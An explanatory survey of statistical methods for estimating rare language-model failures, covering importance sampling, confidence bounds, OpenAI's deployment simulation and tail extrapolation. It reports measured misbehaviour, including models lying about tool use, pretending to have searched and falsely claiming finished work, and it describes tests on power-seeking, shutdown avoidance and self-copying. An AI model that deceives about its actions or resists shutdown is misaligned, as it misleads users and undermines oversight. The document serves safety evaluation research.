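Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the codes as random gives a good estimate.

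In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that searching for inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, which gave estimates of zero. Their alternative method searches among possible activations. It relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so a poor fit can bias its estimates.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to models that almost always answer correctly. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school mathematics problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on these problems.

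The failures were heavily concentrated on a few values. In one template, 82% of GPT-OSS's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In one such problem, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In another template, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water part of a recipe's sugar-to-water ratio was 1. The model often tried to convert cups to teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.

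To find these values automatically, the researchers used the cross-entropy method:

1. Start with every value equally likely, and test the model on a random batch of problems.
2. Count how often each value appears among the failures, using weights to correct for any values that the current proposal favours.
3. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards these frequencies, then draw a new batch. Repeat for ten rounds.
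4. Mix the final proposal with the original distribution, which gets a share λ of 10% to 50%, and use the mixture to estimate μ.

The last step limits the weight of any problem to at most 1/λ, which is 10 when λ is 10%. This limit applies to the whole weight, rather than to each token as in Angell and colleagues' method.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on a problem about harvesting fruit. The next largest for any combination of model and template was about 17-fold, and most were more than twofold. Kim and colleagues measured these savings by drawing repeatedly from answers they had already generated and stored for every version of each problem. The method uses observed failures to update its proposal, so a batch with no failures leaves the proposal unchanged.

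### Majority voting

For each problem, Kim and colleagues took K answers and graded only the most common one, counting ties as failures. This is *majority voting*, which people often use to make a model more reliable. It removes scattered errors but leaves errors on queries where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

Suppose all wrong answers to a problem agree, and each vote uses 16 answers. If the model gets the problem wrong 10% of the time, only about one vote in 16,000 fails. If it gets the problem wrong 90% of the time, almost every vote fails. Voting therefore pushes each query's failure probability towards 0 or 1, which makes a model more like the hypothetical model B, whose failures all come from the same few queries.

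Importance sampling can then save much more, as these results show:

| Problem and model | Answers per vote (K) | Failure rate | Saving in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit harvest, Gemini | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 times |
| | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 times |
| | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Fish length, Qwen | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 times |
| | 16 | 0.061% | 16 times |
| Popcorn, Gemini | 4 | 5.5% | 1.1 times |
| | 16 | 2.6% | 1.0 times |

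With 16 answers per vote, nearly all failures on the fruit problem came from versions in which Gemini had to multiply 35 by 43. These make up only about one in 540 versions, so a proposal that concentrates on them can save many samples. On the popcorn problem, the failures were spread more widely, and the method saved almost no samples.

The savings are calculated by counting each vote as one sample, whether it uses 4 answers or 16. That is fair when comparing two methods with the same number of answers per vote (K), but a test with K = 16 still needs 16 answers per problem. More importantly, the failure rates apply to a system that votes. On the fruit problem, Gemini's failure rate with four answers per vote was nine times its rate with 16. An operator who gives each user a single answer needs the single-answer failure rate, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective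 at measuring it because scattered errors are harder to target.

### Failures outside the proposal's reach

None of these methods guarantees finding every important kind of failure. Angell and colleagues' proposal makes refusals less likely, so it may miss harmful outputs that don't depend on skipping a refusal. Kim and colleagues' proposal treats the values in a problem as independent, so it can be inefficient when only certain combinations cause failures. It also provides no information about problems that don't fit the templates.

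A proposal that targets too narrow a set of failures can lead to an estimate that is too low. Liu and colleagues tested this by building proposals for highly toxic stories, then lowering the toxicity threshold and reusing the same samples to estimate the new, higher failure rate. At the lowest threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low. Liu and colleagues' estimates were off by only 1% to 14%, because their samples came from the original model and included milder failures.

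Mixing in samples from the original model gives some protection against failures that a proposal misses. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 outputs for one query from the original model and 9,000 from the proposal. If the 1,000 contain no failures of the kinds that the proposal misses, the rule of three limits the combined probability of those failures to 0.3%. The weighted estimate might be one in a million, but the missed failures could still be 3,000 times as common. To lower the limit to one in a million without assumptions about the proposal, the tester would need about 3 million samples from the original model with none of these failures.

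## From a certified rate to billions of deployment queries

A tester who draws one sample for each of 3,000 random queries and finds no failures can say, at 95% confidence, that μ is at most 0.001. Call this certified bound ε. If an operator then serves n queries from the same distribution, with one output each, the expected number of failures is at most nε, and the chance of at least one failure is at most

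1 − (1 − ε)^n

For a billion queries, the first limit is a million failures and the second is practically 100%. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, which is a billion in under ten hours.

The same clean test is also compatible with no failures at all, because ε is only an upper limit. Lowering it takes proportionally more clean tests:

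| Clean tests | ε | Expected failures in a billion queries | Chance of any failure in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001 | at most 1,000,000 | at most 100% |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | at most 1,000 | at most 100% |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | at most 1 | at most 63% |
| 58 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | at most 0.05 | at most 5% |

To certify less than one expected failure in a billion queries, a tester needs about three billion tests without a failure, which is more than a day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. If the grader wrongly flags one acceptable output in 10,000, people would have to read about 300,000 flagged outputs to confirm that none was a real failure. A single real failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of tests.

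These limits don't cover attackers, whose queries don't follow the test distribution.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. If μ is above 0.001, fewer than 5% of tests with 3,000 random queries will find no failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) points out that once the test is over, the interval either contains the true failure rate or it doesn't.

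The confidence level therefore applies once, to the test, and the bound is either right every day or wrong every day for as long as the model and the traffic stay the same. Treating each day as a separate 5% risk would wrongly give a 99.4% chance that the bound fails at least once in 100 days, because all 100 days depend on the same test. Even a correct bound limits only the average. If μ is exactly 0.001, about half of all days will have slightly more than nε failures.

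Even at 95% confidence, the bound can be wrong for more than 5% of the models that pass. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model, and μ is slightly above 0.001 for all of them. About five will pass, and the bound will be wrong for all five.

### The chance that the next n queries are clean

To calculate the probability that future queries will be clean, a tester needs a prior, which says how likely each value of μ was before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N clean trials, the probability of each value is proportional to (1 − μ)^N. Averaging the chance of n more clean trials, (1 − μ)^n, over these values gives

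P(next n are all clean) = (N + 1)/(N + n + 1)

When the number of test queries, n, equals the number of deployment queries, N, this probability is just over one half. After a clean test of 3,000 queries, there is therefore about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, but only about a three in a million chance that the next billion will be. For a 95% chance that the next billion are clean, the tester would need about 19 billion test queries, all clean.

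Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the software has a 50:50 chance of lasting another t₀ hours.

Under a uniform prior, 3,000 clean tests raise the probability that μ is below 0.001 from 0.1% to 95%, in line with the certified bound, even though the prior may look too pessimistic at the start. For a billion queries, however, it matters whether μ is below about 10⁻⁹, and 3,000 tests provide almost no evidence about that.

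### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their earlier paper grew out of requirements that some safety-critical systems fail with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even at that rate, an aircraft system used in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure.

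*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) starts from the same formula as above, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is a constant chance of failure per input. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, observing one failure would take over a million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

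Finding and fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly tested and repaired a program. They estimated that it would take about 42 years to find the last bug that had to be removed, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and testers ran it 1,000 times faster. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability by less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

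Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least that safe. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the same rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

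The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, one participant calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Developers of language models can test more easily because they can run many copies at once without putting anyone on the road at risk. They may well be able to afford three million tests, but grading three billion outputs for every new version would be much harder.

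### Evidence other than test results

One objection to these calculations is that a developer may have good reasons to expect a low failure rate before testing, such as experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle, but show how strong the prior belief would have to be. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. Under one prior that gives this result, the assessor already put the chance at 45.8% before the test.

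Track records don't easily justify such a prior. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the formula above gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes, the next project still has an 8% chance of falling short.

Another reply is that a system's structure can provide evidence of its reliability. If the system fails only when several safeguards fail together, each safeguard can be much less reliable than the whole. Butler and Finelli considered three programs that vote on each output, each wrong once in a million runs. With one run per second and independent errors, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%, and showing that joint errors are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe.

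Safety filters developed independently can still make correlated errors, because some queries are harder than others. Suppose that on query x, each of two filters misses a harmful output with probability p(x), independently of the other. The overall chance that both miss is then the average of p(x)² over queries. If each filter misses 0.1% of harmful outputs overall, both miss one in a million if all queries are equally hard, or one in 1,000 if they always miss the same ones.

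Some designs avoid the need for this kind of independence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes one that pairs a complex main system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. An assessor can then assume that the chance of both failing is at most the chance that the main system fails multiplied by the chance that the backup has any fault. For an AI agent, the backup might be an account with no permission to delete files. A second language model used as a filter wouldn't qualify, because it is too complex for anyone to argue that it never fails.

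In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into operation, although methods were improving. The safest course may be not to rely on such dependability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection.

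### Why the number of failures varies from day to day

When queries recur, the expected number of failures is still nμ, but two models with the same μ can have very different spreads around that number.

Suppose an operator serves a million queries a day with either model A, which fails 0.1% of the time on every query, or model B, which always fails on 0.1% of queries. If each query is an independent draw, both models average 1,000 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 32. Variation in p(x) makes no difference here, because each query drawn has the same overall 0.1% chance of failing.

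Now suppose that the day's traffic consists of 1,000 random queries, each sent 1,000 times, perhaps by automated programs. Model A's failures have the same distribution as before. Model B has no failures on 37% of days, exactly 1,000 on another 37%, and at least 2,000 on the rest. The standard deviation of its daily failure count is about 1,000. Its variance has grown by a factor equal to the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of times each query is sent.

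The extra spread comes from bursts, when something such as a news story brings in many copies of a query at once. A query that makes up a steady share of traffic doesn't have this effect. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that in 3% of a sample of public ChatGPT conversations, the user wrote only a greeting. A test of 3,000 such conversations would include about 90 greetings, so the tester would notice if the model often failed on them.

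Bursts lower the chance of at least one failure, so 1 − (1 − ε)^n remains a valid upper limit. In the example, that chance falls from almost 100% to 63% for model B. But an operator who plans for 1,000 incidents a day could see none for several days and then 3,000 at once.

### From messages to conversations and users

A rate per message can sound much smaller than the corresponding rate per user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both for three kinds of sensitive conversation. The figures count signs of distress or attachment, not failures by the model, but converting between the two rates works the same way.

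| Possible sign | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | Share of users if messages were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.25% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.75% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2% |

The last column assumes that every user sends 25 messages a week, the average implied by United Nations University's figures of 2.5 billion messages a day and 700 million weekly users. For psychosis or mania, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^25, or 0.25% of users. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is about a quarter of that, because the messages showing these signs are concentrated in fewer people. Dividing the average of 0.0025 such messages per user by the 0.07% of users who send any gives about 3.6 messages per affected user. This is a rough estimate, since OpenAI rounded the message rate to 0.01%.

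The same calculation doesn't work for the row on suicide because OpenAI used different definitions for users and messages. For users, it counted only explicit signs of planning or intent, but for messages it counted both explicit and implicit signs. Some of the gap between the last two columns therefore comes from the different definitions.

The average number of affected messages per user sets an upper limit on the share of affected users, because each of those users must have at least one. There is no equally simple lower limit. If a few very heavy users wrote all the affected messages, the share of affected users could even be below the share of affected messages. The share of affected users also depends on the period measured. If 0.07% of users are affected each week, the share over a year could range from about 0.07%, with the same people affected every week, to 3.6%, with different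 people every week.

There is another reason not to treat the model's failures as independent across messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade over a long conversation. A low average rate per message could therefore hide a high rate late in long conversations. To bound the rate per conversation, a tester should sample whole conversations and count those with at least one failure. If N random conversations have no failures, the 95% bound is 3/N, however many messages they contain. To bound the rate per user, the tester should sample users and count them in the same way.

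Multiplying the share of sensitive messages by a model's failure rate on difficult test conversations also gives an unreliable estimate of failures in deployment. OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-5 responded as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations. Multiplying the remaining 8% by a 0.01% share of sensitive messages would give eight bad responses per million messages. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

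### Simulating a deployment before release

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes its test queries from recent traffic so that they resemble future ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
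2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and measure its rate. This rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the results.

Each conversation up to the deleted response is one query, and the new model answers it once.

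The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only users who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business customers, developers' own applications and conversations with attached files, so the results don't describe all of OpenAI's traffic. A GPT-5 model graded the final response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools.

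Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

### How good the forecasts were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

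These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, so an operator relying on it would have expected 17,000 cases in a billion responses instead of 352,000.

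Chance can't explain an error that large. The forecast used about 200,000 conversations, so 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three observed failures, and the 95% upper limit would be about 4 per 100,000. A certified bound from this simulation would have been wrong by a factor of nine, because the simulation differed from real use in ways that the statistics don't account for.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Any gap between these results and the real ones had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate responses, which they have since fixed.

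Tools such as web search are harder to reproduce because their results change over time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' replies. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to online services.

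The simulation's forecasts were best for the largest changes in behaviour. Among types of disallowed content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right for 12 of 13. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 right. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would do better, and the results didn't support this.

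The GPT-5.4 test was only partly a forecast. The team registered predictions before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after the release but before looking at the results. The comparisons for earlier models were entirely retrospective.

Traffic also changes. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A rate measured before release can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

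### Failures too rare for the simulation

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a simulation of 200,000 conversations, a failure at that rate would appear once on average, and not at all 37% of the time. In a billion messages, it would happen about 5,000 times. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

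The threshold for discovering new kinds of misbehaviour was higher. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and assumed they would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. A type with a rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so they could cover up to ten new types at 95% confidence overall. They found no new types, but one just below the threshold could still occur almost 29,000 times in a billion responses.

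Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit detects everything above ten cases. The only new type in the period studied was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have caught it before release, but it was fairly common.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so the company tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. For the three models that Williams and colleagues compared, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private traffic.

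Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models, using about 100,000 WildChat conversations and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Even with errors that large, the forecasts could separate common failures from rare ones, because the real rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at a similar rate in the WildChat test and in real use, even though the conversations were older than the behaviour.

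The forecasts were less accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Few WildChat conversations involve such tasks, and about two thirds of those sampled have two user messages or fewer.

The smaller sample also limits what the test can detect. A failure has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations only if its true rate is about 0.003% or higher. At 0.003%, it would occur about 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Estimating the rate of much rarer failures requires extrapolating beyond the test.

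## Forecasting the worst queries in a deployment larger than the test

A test of 1,000 queries with no failures gives little assurance about a deployment of a million, and even OpenAI's much larger Deployment Simulation can miss rare failures. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed extrapolating from test queries to a larger deployment. Their method measures the failure probability p(x) of every test query, including queries that almost never fail. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how high p(x) will get among many more queries.

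### Three forecasts from one curve

The forecasts all use a curve, Q(n), which is the value of p(x) that one query in n exceeds. From it, the method predicts three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest p(x) among n queries. The forecast is Q(n).
- **The failure-prone share**, q(τ), is the share of queries with p(x) above τ. If Q(n) equals τ when n is 50,000, the forecast is one in 50,000.
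- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries is sampled once. The method simulates n values of p(x), taking the top 1/m of the distribution from the extrapolated curve and the rest from the m test queries.

The highest p(x) in a deployment depends partly on chance, so Q(n) is only a typical value for it. On average, one query in a deployment of n has a p(x) above Q(n), and the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

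### How the method extrapolates

1. Measure p(x) for each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A p(x) of 10⁻¹⁰ has a score of −3.1, 0.001 has −1.9, and 0.5 has 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high as each one. For the i-th highest score, this is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
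5. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred the formula in step 3 from a graph in the original paper. Scores have no upper limit, so the line can continue indefinitely and still give a probability between 0 and 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values approaches one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of values above ψ is

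1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − c)/s))

where c sets the location and s the spread. For high scores this is nearly e^(−(ψ − c)/s), and its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/s.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching more queries for a higher p(x) is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't show that a given model's scores will follow it.

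### A worked example

Suppose a tester measures p(x) for 999 queries, and the ten highest scores are −1.95, −2.25, −2.30, −2.45, −2.50, −2.52, −2.60, −2.62, −2.68 and −2.70. The riskiest query has a p(x) of 0.0009 and the tenth riskiest about 0.0000003, so sampling each query once would probably produce no failures.

The shares in step 3 are 1/1,000, 2/1,000 and so on up to 10/1,000. Least squares gives a = −3.13 and b = −13.09. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is (11.51 − 13.09)/3.13 = −0.50, which converts to a p(x) of 19%.

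| Queries in deployment | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 45% |

The same line predicts that about one in 1.5 million queries fails more than half the time. The aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 76%, compared with 19% for the worst query, because the small risks of many queries add up.

### Tests on dangerous substances

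The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, 10 chemical and 9 biological. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers split these at random into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by reusing queries, which slightly understates the true risk because the extra queries are all repeats.

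Most of the results don't use sampled outputs. For worst-query risk and aggregate risk, p(x) was the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, calculated from its token probabilities. This takes little compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. For the failure-prone share, p(x) was the probability of one informative keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. This can be much higher than the chance of a harmful answer, because it is calculated as if the model had already begun one.

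The comparison method, log-normal, assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve and fits that curve to the whole test set. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's forecasts were wrong, converted from the average error in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Failure-prone share, keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
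| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 19 | 330 |

The straight line did much better in all three cases, but a typical error of 47-fold is still large. Larger test sets helped. For worst-query risk, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the typical error by a factor of almost five.

Some forecasts were also much worse than the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. If that figure and the 47-fold average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In a more favourable comparison, they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000 and found that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of 10.

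For safety, underestimating risk is usually worse than overestimating it. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Even someone who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the worst query about 63% of the time, so the straight-line forecasts were clearly too high on average.

### The check with sampled outputs

To test the method on p(x) itself, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries. They sampled 100 outputs per query, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a failure. An output counted as a failure if it contained the substance's keyword anywhere, which is a crude test of whether an answer is useful.

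The worst-query forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the deployment's worst query would be no riskier than the test's was typically off by a factor of about 3. When no test query had a p(x) above 0.5 but a deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. That figure doesn't count false alarms.

These errors are much smaller than those for the fixed sentence, but the task was also easier. The deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and with 100 samples per query, the smallest nonzero p(x) the researchers could observe was 0.01. The result is therefore little evidence of how well extrapolation works from probabilities of one in a million.

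Estimating p(x) with less computation would allow larger tests with realistic outputs. Angell and colleagues propose their importance sampling method for this purpose, and Parulekar and Liu suggest the same use for their estimates. Pernice and Aranguri describe another method in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They blend a model's token scores with those of a less safe version, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. On a small Qwen model, this was about as good as plain sampling at identifying which apparently safe prompts would fail at least once in 100,000 samples, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. But the method extrapolates along a straight line of its own, so using it in the forecast would mean extrapolating twice.

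### Tests on misaligned actions

Failures can also come from ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. These results also used token probabilities, with p(x) as the probability that the model assigned to the misaligned answer.

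The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, respectively, on questions where no test prompt had pushed p(x) above 0.5, the questions for which a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods were about equally accurate. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do in a real task.

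A final experiment used the forecasts to help choose which of two models should write queries in an automated search for failures. Choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the results differed more than a hundredfold, it identified the better model 79% of the time.

### Ten points set the line

Changing one score in the worked example can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest test query had a p(x) of 0.0002 instead of 0.0009, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 19% to 9%. If its p(x) were 0.007, the forecast would rise to 52%. These changes in p(x) shift the query's score by 0.2 and 0.35. Shifts of this size are normal, because with a tail this steep the highest score has a standard deviation of about 0.4 across random test sets.

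Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the error when the tail is a straight line. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the typical error is equivalent to getting the size of the deployment wrong by a factor of about 25. Better ways of fitting the same ten scores could reduce the average squared error by at most about half.

They also explain why the forecasts tend to be too high. Step 3 treats the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is rarer than that on average. The method therefore overestimates how quickly scores rise as queries get rarer, and the way it fits the line exaggerates this. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast matches the expected worst query in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. The bias grows as the method extrapolates further, as Jones and colleagues had also noticed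 in their search experiment. The shape of the tail can cancel or reverse the bias, so it isn't a dependable safety margin.

Using more than ten scores reduces the noise but brings in less extreme queries, which may follow a different pattern. This trade-off is common in the field. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that its estimators use only the small part of the sample that is relevant to extrapolation.

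### The tail can bend

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. That prediction can fail because many lakes have a layer in which the temperature drops abruptly, and the method may fail in a similar way.

Extreme value theory doesn't rule out such changes, because it describes what happens as samples become very large, and a test of 1,000 queries may not be large enough. Even when the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, the line can curve. For example, if scores follow a bell curve, very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies. The forecast will then tend to be too high, whereas a tail heavier than the line implies will tend to make it too low.

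Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude. They argue that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and checking the last three against data would require a test of comparable size. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which fitted similar curves to the severity of language models' errors, treats the fitted slope as a summary of the distribution's shape, not as a reliable way to extrapolate.

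### A separate kind of failure is invisible

Suppose that, in the worked example, one query in 100,000 triggers a separate fault and always fails. A test of 999 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, in which case its ten highest scores would be unchanged. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 19%, but there is a 63% chance that the deployment would include a query with a p(x) of 100%. Fitting the line differently would not fix this, because the test contains no information about the fault.

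Schwarzer and Niekum looked for underestimates on real prompts, using 85,601 ChatGPT prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They made forecasts for eleven open-weight models from tests of 44 prompts, with 200 random draws for each deployment size. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

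This isn't a replication of the original experiments. The tests were smaller, the behaviour was a single word, and the range of 5 to 246 uses only the worst deployment size for each model. Schwarzer and Niekum didn't repeat the experiment on dangerous substances because it would have required releasing potentially harmful material. Their results do show that the method, which tended to overestimate in the original experiments, doesn't do so for every behaviour and set of prompts.

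### The forecast depends on who writes the queries

In the original experiments, the test and deployment queries for each substance came from the same pool. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt to the model.

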